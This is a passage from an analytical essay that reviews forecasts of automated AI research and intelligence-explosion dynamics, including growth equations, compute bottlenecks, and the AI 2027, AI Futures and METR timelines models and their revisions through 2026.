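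If AI supplies all the effort, and R rises in proportion to A because better software lets the same chips do more research, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months, the results are:

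| | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 1.23 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Doublings in the first two years | 3.1 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Time for ten doublings | 15 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

The difference is modest over two years, though enormous over ten doublings. Knowing only that λ exceeds β would therefore give a forecaster little reason to expect dramatic change in 2027.

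Over two years, the size of the initial jump matters more than the feedback that follows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* separates the two effects. Automation first makes progress much faster than it is today, and feedback then determines whether it accelerates further. Suppose automation immediately makes research ten times faster, so that the first doubling takes 18 days instead of six months. Even at λ = 0.7, where progress slows afterwards, A doubles about 11 times in two years, a gain of more than 2,000-fold. Forecasters who expect such a jump can therefore predict very rapid progress over two years even if they doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

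At λ = 1.2, the same jump takes the formula to infinity in under five months, which no real process does. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the "generation time", the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. But a company has to train and test each new AI model before using it to develop the next one. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but simple economic models make the most extreme outcomes look easier to reach than they are.

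### Experiments need chips

AI labour has been the only input considered so far. AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and software that writes experiments faster doesn't supply more chips to run them.

The simplest way to add compute is a Cobb–Douglas function, in which each input has a fixed exponent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

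R = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Ten times as much labour with the same compute then gives only about 3.5 times as much research effort. If AI labour grows in proportion to A while compute stays fixed, R grows as A^0.55, and progress accelerates only if 0.55λ exceeds β. At β = 1, λ must be above 1.8. With λ = 1.2, which gave accelerating progress before, each doubling now takes about 1.27 times as long as the last.

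A Cobb–Douglas function still assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The two may substitute for each other less well than that. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case. With equal weights on the two inputs, the general form is

R = (½ labour^ρ + ½ compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however much labour a company adds. If both inputs start at 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Unlimited AI labour can therefore only double research effort at σ = 0.5, but can raise it 16-fold at σ = 0.8 and 512-fold at σ = 0.9. As research effort, R, approaches the ceiling, it stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so the acceleration ends.

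A small error in σ can therefore change the forecast from a brief speed-up to one that lasts for years, and nobody has measured σ well. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the function. The results differed on whether labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare the results, or at least ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of each.

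A two-year forecast doesn't have to assume that compute stays fixed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would make it about 11 times as large in two years. Companies also have good reason to buy more research compute when AI makes their researchers more productive. Tadepalli argues that this makes it easy to credit AI labour with progress that the extra chips made possible.

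### What Kaplan's statement implies

Some versions of the compute objection concern training rather than experiments. If better models always required much larger training runs, automated researchers would soon have to wait for new data centres. Kaplan's statement in December that recent gains came mostly from algorithmic progress is evidence against this, especially since the models Anthropic trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations included some of the strongest at the time. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that as AI takes on more algorithmic research, progress could speed up even without much larger training runs.

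Some of the gains came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the 10²⁶ figure includes training done after pretraining. The figure covers most but not all of the year's models, and a commenter there notes that the strongest could have used more.

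The statement is a much weaker answer to the objection about experiments. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the rest. A company could get most of its progress from better algorithms and still need a fast-growing supply of chips to find them. Recent progress came while that supply was growing, so it can't show what would have happened with a fixed supply.

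When training runs are smaller, realistic tests need less compute, which eases the experiment bottleneck but doesn't remove it. A budget of 10²⁷ operations allows one test at 10²⁷ operations or ten at 10²⁶.

### Estimates of the feedback

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either exponent alone. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must offset the growing difficulty. λ times the growth rate of R then equals β times the growth rate of A, so λ/β is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Many forecasters call this ratio r, and the simple model produces acceleration only if r is above 1. Forethought compared software progress with the number of researchers in the field and found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which favours acceleration.

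Cunningham and colleagues use a less optimistic approach, which does not assume that research effort rises in proportion to A. They multiply r by the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capability, and by the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in A. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1.

They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that a one-point rise is a fixed proportional gain. On that measure, the third factor is about 6.5, based on Epoch AI's data. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had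 to speed up Anthropic's research by about 15%.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

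That conclusion depends heavily on which estimate of software progress goes into r. Cunningham and colleagues list several published ones. If research effort still triples each year, the required gain per ECI point changes as follows:

| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 18% |
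| 3-fold (pretraining) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in progress, r is lower and the requirement is higher.

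The 9% is also an average over about a year and a half, while the condition concerns the next ECI point. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average over those points would be 19%, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

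They also describe a second way to estimate the same factor, which supports a more sceptical conclusion. Older research on the trade-off between model quality and quantity suggests that one ECI point is worth roughly 15–30% more AI researchers of the previous quality. The gain in total research effort is that percentage times the share of the research budget that the company spends on running AI researchers. AI companies don't publish this share, but it would have to be above one half to reach the threshold even if an ECI point is worth 30% more researchers. If a point is worth only 15% more, spending the entire budget on AI researchers would not quite be enough.

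Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) summarised the work in a July METR note with the same title. They called the calibration very loose and said the most uncertain relationship was how much an increase in model capability speeds up algorithmic progress. They listed reasons why an acceleration might not last but found none overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Gains that depend on scale

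Another complication is that some algorithms work much better in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that innovations that help equally at every scale accounted for only about a tenth of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Nearly all the rest came from dividing compute better between model size and training data, and from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

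Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, 28 times at 10¹⁷ and, by extrapolation, 91 times at the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore came from growing compute, and new algorithms would improve efficiency less if compute stopped growing.

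Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, before compute has grown much. An invented example in the paper compares a 2025 model that used 10²⁵ operations with a 2026 model that used three times as many. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they would be only 2.5 times as efficient.

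That is a drop of about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, the scale that matters for r, and it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. The numbers are illustrative, but even a modest correction can change the answer when r is close to 1.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that several widely used techniques, including a faster way to compute attention and a better way to encode the position of words, help even in very small models. Its experiments suggest that researchers could keep making progress even if their compute were limited.

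Better data may matter more than either kind of algorithm. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes. If the same holds at large scale, the pace of automated research depends partly on whether AI can produce good training data. Filtering old text looks like a one-off gain, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but AI systems could help build the practice tasks that reinforcement learning needs, which companies are only starting to learn to make well.

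### Naam's case for a slow loop

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and asks whether even fully autonomous research would keep speeding itself up. Using the model from Cunningham and colleagues, he concludes that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

This is much more pessimistic than the 9% calculation, in which the product of the three factors is about 0.56 and the loop would need to be only 1.8 times stronger. More cautious assumptions bring the two estimates closer. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that coding agents plausibly make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. If the agents make them twice as productive instead of four times, and labour counts for only 0.55 of research effort, the loop would have to be about 6.5 times stronger, which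 is within Naam's range. The dispute is largely about how much AI helps researchers now and how much a shortage of compute reduces that help.

Naam also argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. In the growth equation, if λ and β are both 1, tripling A every year requires research effort to triple every year. A company with 1,000 researchers and no AI labour would need 9,000 researchers two years later. Few companies could hire that quickly for long, so AI labour might at first only fill the gap. The trend line could therefore stay straight even if AI contributed a lot.

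Naam still expects AI progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Naam's argument is against a self-sustaining explosion. It is weaker against a large one-off jump, which could be enough to make a two-year forecast come true.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He then expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

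The main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities.

Patel argues that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and they value a proof partly for the ideas it leads to. An AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Patiently testing one idea after another, including combinations borrowed from neighbouring fields, would therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Patel gives the transformer as an example. The AI researcher Sholto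 Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already found that attention, its central mechanism, was useful.

The weak point in the comparison is how much computing it takes to check an answer. Checking a formal proof takes little, but the only sure way to find out whether a training recipe works at full scale is to train a large model with it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new architectures.

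The transformer supports Patel's view, since it was already six times as efficient at a scale small enough to test with very little compute. Davidson gives a hypothetical counterexample, a design that is 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. An automated researcher that relied on small runs might discard it. If most of the remaining improvements are of this kind, thousands of AI researchers would still have to wait for the same chips to test them at scale.

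AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving until someone makes the other process more efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks the fruit within its reach, so a burst of early successes does not show that it can reach the rest. The public optimisation projects that METR followed up to August 2026 showed no clear acceleration, which fits this model, although agents have improved since then.

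Patel's second step, from AI research to every other field, needs a separate argument. Cunningham and colleagues show that a loop can accelerate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms while broader abilities lag behind, for instance because data on other kinds of work are scarce. But they add that an AI good only at optimisation might discover a method that lets models learn new jobs from very few examples. Patel's timetable from an SAR to expertise in every field depends on such a discovery, or on narrow skills carrying over more than they have so far.

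### Slow adoption and the research loop

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to short timelines on different grounds. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to adopt them are separate steps, and adoption usually takes decades because people, companies and laws change slowly. Much of the information AI would need about a job also becomes available only when people start using AI in that job.

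There is good evidence for slow adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But models improved very rapidly over the same period. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay that is itself sceptical of sudden takeoffs, recommends treating model progress and adoption as separate questions because models can improve quickly while society changes slowly.

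Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an SAR in 2027, because one could exist inside a single company that is eager to use it. Slow adoption is a stronger objection to forecasts that the whole economy will have changed by then. It is also relevant to the panel's version of AGI, which covers occupations where AI has had little practice.

Adoption does affect research indirectly, because customers' payments help AI companies buy chips and their use of the products generates data. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in a fuller version of their model, but expect them to work more slowly than the research loop. Investors currently pay for much of the computing, so their expectations matter more than revenue in the short run. Local opposition matters too, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

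## Models that turn trends into dates

The growth equation shows whether AI research could speed itself up, but not when. To get a date, a forecaster also has to judge where AI stands now, how far away the milestone is, and how quickly the drivers of progress will grow. A timelines model combines those judgements.

In most such models, the modeller chooses a milestone, estimates the capability it requires (often in effective compute), projects the growth of chips, staff and software, and adds an allowance for AI speeding up its own development. Since most of these numbers are uncertain, the modeller gives each one a range. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by the end of 2027 is the model's probability that it will arrive by then.

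If a milestone needs between 100 and a million times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows between fivefold and 15-fold a year, the milestone is between 1.7 and 8.6 years away. Randomly sampling from these ranges produces a smooth curve with a median and an 80% interval, but the curve's width comes from the ranges the modeller chose. The probability of reaching the milestone in the next two years is therefore a guess if the ranges are guesses.

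### Biological anchors

Early forecasters used the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's operations per second in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999, he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made the same kind of comparison and predicted the late 2020s.

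In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train, rather than run, a system like the brain. Cotra then projected spending on training, the price of compute and algorithmic progress to find when such a training run would become affordable. The median date for "transformative AI", defined as AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, was 2050. Cotra moved it to about 2040 in a 2022 update.

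*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the inputs to Cotra's model with later data. The blog is run by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. The later estimate was 200% a year, or a threefold gain. Cotra had warned in the original report of having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

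Such an error can shift a forecast by about five years. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the later estimate, a ten-billion-fold gap in effective compute takes about 15 years to close with algorithmic progress of 30% a year, and a little under ten with 200%. The difference would be larger if growth in compute slowed, because software progress would then have to close more of the gap.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's method of estimating the training compute AGI would require and added the automation of AI research. It first forecast AGI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it forecasts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Both models had a reasonable structure, but errors in their inputs shifted their forecasts by a decade.

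### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, *AI 2027* set the requirement with a newer measure, METR's time horizons. Its milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. This is somewhat harder to reach than an Automated Coder (AC).

The simpler of their two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. In one version, which received 45% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the equation that this rule implies. With t in months, the horizon is

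H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

The modelled horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is the first doubling time, 4.5 months, divided by the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time. Neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder requires affects this figure. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though its median moved to 2035.

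The curve also hid a large disagreement. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, thought 1.5 working months would do. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, AI reaches those levels after about 73 and 45 months, a difference of more than two years. With shrinking doublings, it reaches them after 37 and 29 months. An 80-fold disagreement about the requirement then moves the date by only eight months. (These figures leave out the extra speed-up from AI research assistance, which the model applied to every version, including the one labelled "exponential".)

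titotal also ran the assistance term backwards. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. And the data could not settle the shape of the curve. METR had 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to them almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, when the other had reached a horizon of only a few months. Six curves that someone could defend gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from under a year away to never.

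The forecasters' preferred method added a benchmark of AI research engineering and a series of further gaps between that benchmark and a superhuman coder. They had published a curve fitted to the benchmark scores, but the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the curve had informed those dates, agreed that they should have explained this better, and said that perhaps the benchmark should not have been in the model.

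### What the corrections changed

The fuller reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), attributes the model's poor fit with past research speeds to a bug. Fixing the bug alone would have delayed the median by about nine months. Fixing it and the problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller changes, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon version. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

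The forecasters had claimed that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and a 30% probability still supports that claim. But anyone who had used the model for a two-year forecast would have relied on a probability nearly twice the corrected value.

Lifland kept the accelerating curve and now thinks it deserved more than 45%. Since METR measures tasks in human working time, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI can reach that level with a finite amount of effective compute, the doublings must eventually come faster. Lifland adds that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two.

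titotal's objection is that the late doublings come implausibly fast. On the model's central numbers, AI would go from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, before any speed-up from automated research. Too little would have changed in that time, in chips, data or staff, to explain the jump.

Lifland's argument is good evidence that the curve bends upwards somewhere, provided AI can become better than people at everything, but it doesn't show where. In the comments on the critique, Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged that the case is much stronger for tasks that take 100 years than for tasks that take a few days, and called their choice of curve "fairly arbitrary". A forecast for 2027 depends on what happens at horizons of weeks and months, where the argument is weakest.

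### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025 with one that simulates AI research in three stages. In the first, AI takes over a company's coding, which lets the company run experiments sooner. This stage ends when the company has an AC. AI then improves at research taste until it matches the best human researcher, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the last stage, AI researchers improve their successors while the company's supply of chips keeps growing.

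The new model gave much later dates. With Lifland's central parameters, the old one had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the larger gap, of about five years, as follows:

- Automation before the superhuman coder has less effect, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns to software research (two years).
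- Compute and staff at the leading company grow more slowly (one year).
- Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour (one year).
- Other parameters changed, mostly those for the growth of time horizons (one year).

Most of this shift came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI. Several newspapers reported it as a retreat by Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the newspapers had compared the scenario's most likely year with the new model's median, and had mistaken results based on Lifland's parameters for Kokotajlo's view.

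The new model has 33 parameters, and the AC date again depends most on the rate at which doublings get easier or harder. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing this rate could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. In a similar check, Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with a plain exponential, which delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. Using a faster recent doubling time of about four months brought the exponential version forward to 2030. Kokotajlo also wondered whether an AC might need an 80% horizon of only one month or one of 100 years.

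After an AC arrives, the parameters for research taste matter most. In the median case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster instead. Simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027 were more likely to have a fast takeoff, partly because the modellers had linked the parameters for coding and taste. A forecast of both an SAR and a TED-AI in 2027 relies on that link, and Kokotajlo was not sure it was correct.

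Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved the median date for coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, and gave an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the distribution in both directions.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa suspected that time horizons were too poorly defined to support so much of the forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a replacement with eight parameters that Kwa built in about 15 hours. It follows software efficiency S and the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do:

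rate of change of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(log(C × S) − log E)).

L is the number of human researchers and C is compute, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's time-horizon curve. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so when f is 50%, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when f is 99%, each gets 100 times as many. As in the growth equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

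The exponent α limits this effect. Under Kwa's ranges, it is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so 100 times as many people per task, with the same compute, raises research output only 1.6-fold to fivefold. Kwa also assumed that AI never automates every task and that abundant work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. With these deliberately cautious assumptions, the median date for 99% automation was 2032.

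The result depends most on β and on v, the speed at which extra capability becomes extra automation. Kwa took 1/v to be between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation then requires effective compute to grow about 1,000-fold at the low end of that range and 240 million-fold at the high end. Kwa started with software growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, which makes effective compute grow 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, the increase in automation would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 years at the high end. Uncertainty about v alone therefore changes the estimate by 4.8 years, which is longer than the two-year period being forecast.

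Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict an SAR before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This is useful evidence against forecasts that an SAR is many decades away. It is less informative about 2027, and Kwa put little weight on the exact date. Kwa also couldn't check the model against the past, because AI automated hardly any AI research before 2025.

### The revisions of 2026

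The table gives the successive forecasts. They concern different milestones, and some are a model's output while others are a person's overall view.

| Date | Whose forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Time-horizon model, Lifland's parameters | Superhuman coder | Median August 2027; November 2029 after corrections |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model, Lifland's parameters | Superhuman coder | 3–5 years later than the original April model |
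| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Median moves from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

Much of the April revision came from new data. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR had revised its measurements and tested stronger models, and the fast trend since 2024 had continued. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

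Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required for an AC from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole revision. The effect would be smaller on an accelerating curve. Opus 4.6 was evidence of how capable AI had become, but only indirect evidence of how capable an AC has to be.

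In August, Lifland and colleagues added revenue and coding uplift as two other ways to set the requirement. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They preferred it because they were less uncertain about what level of uplift corresponds to an AC. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an AC would need 20x. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an AC in about May 2028.

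The pace of growth is the weak point here too. Surveys of Anthropic staff implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for an unusually strong model. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the forecast for the AC is about November 2027. Kokotajlo had chosen five months partly out of respect for colleagues who had the impression that growth was slower.

Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person estimated the parameters for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but acknowledged that their existing views might have biased them.

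Starting with the August update, the forecasts also assumed that AI development would go as fast as was technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so the new assumption may explain a small part of any later change.

### The November methods

Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, perhaps mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had raised the pace by a factor of 1.7. If labour has an exponent of 0.55 in research effort, as in Greenblatt's version of the Cobb–Douglas function, AI would have to make staff at least 2.6 times as productive to have that effect.

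The authors' August models had given this very little chance. Even the most aggressive distribution, Kokotajlo's, had put less than 4% on an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November 2026. They therefore tried several simpler methods alongside the full model:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend labour uplift, as AI company staff report it, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
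| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with an acceleration of 1.7x | Median February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which makes their forecasts conservative in that respect. But the six methods don't provide independent evidence. Several use Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity, which the authors warn may be too optimistic. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the full model. Davidson's toy model gives its result only if AI research can accelerate without more chips, which is disputed.

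The last method keeps the model and its ranges unchanged, runs the simulations, and discards every run that does not match the acceleration inferred from METR's report. Of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7x by November. In the surviving runs, the random draws happened to make AI unusually good at research. In the median surviving run, AI already matches a median human researcher's taste in September 2026, so an SAR soon follows. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2x in May moved the predicted dates later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x over six months is slower than in a typical surviving run.

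This is a standard way to learn from evidence, and it is better than leaving a contradicted forecast unchanged. One weakness here is that it treats 1.7x as known, while METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical one. At 1.3x, with the same share due to AI, the acceleration from AI would be only about 1.2x. A fuller calculation would include runs across the whole range and weight each one, and the many runs near 1.2x would make the forecast date later.

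Filtering also cannot fix a wrong equation, because every surviving run uses it. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the failure, including different parameters and different equations, and reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Readers have reason to be less confident of that, given what outside critics found in the 2025 model.

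The TED-AI forecast goes further beyond the evidence than the SAR forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report concerned the automation of AI research, so it does not address doubts that an AI excelling at this research would soon lead to one that is expert in every field. The 35–65% figure depends heavily on the AI Futures Project's conversion of research ability into general ability, which the project had described as very rough and which the new evidence did not test.

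### Sound updating or loose models

It can be reasonable to change a forecast. Mowshowitz thinks the November changes were in the right direction, and complains mainly that people should have made them months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have overreacted, and notes that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can change the predicted date a lot.

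A good forecaster's probabilities should not jump often. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032. Spreading the difference evenly over those five years gives about 14% by the end of 2027. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is harder to build than full coding automation, so its chance by the end of 2027 can't have been higher than that. In November 2026, Lifland considered an SAR likely by the end of 2027.

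Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 14% chance, and later raises some of those forecasts to 50%. If both sets of forecasts are well calibrated, the forecaster can raise at most 28% of them. Otherwise more than 14% of the events would happen, and the original forecasts would have been too low. A jump like Lifland's should therefore happen at most a little more than one time in four. It is somewhat surprising, but one such jump doesn't show that the December forecast was careless. (The new condition about technical feasibility makes the comparison a little less exact.)

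The 4% is harder to attribute to bad luck. Someone who fully trusted that figure would need evidence 24 times as likely with the acceleration as without it to consider the acceleration as likely as not. METR's wide range makes it doubtful that the report was evidence that strong. The authors' response makes more sense if they had never fully trusted the model, as they had said from the start. But then readers should not have trusted its probabilities for 2027 either, whether they were low in August or high in November.

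The reasons for the revisions also differ too much to count as one steady process of learning. The move to later dates in December 2025 came mostly from changes to the equations. The April revision combined new measurements with a lower requirement for an AC. In November, the modellers gave an outside report more weight than the model. They responded sensibly each time to what they had learned, but the model did little to limit how far the date could move. One commenter on titotal's critique argued that "you might as well draw the graph by hand" if you pick a sensitive curve and then the parameters that feel right.

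That is too harsh, because outsiders can check a model's explicit assumptions more thoroughly than a hand-drawn graph. Such checks allowed titotal to find a bug and two outsiders to move a published median by 27 months. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to routinely test influential AI models as thoroughly as others test climate and economic models.

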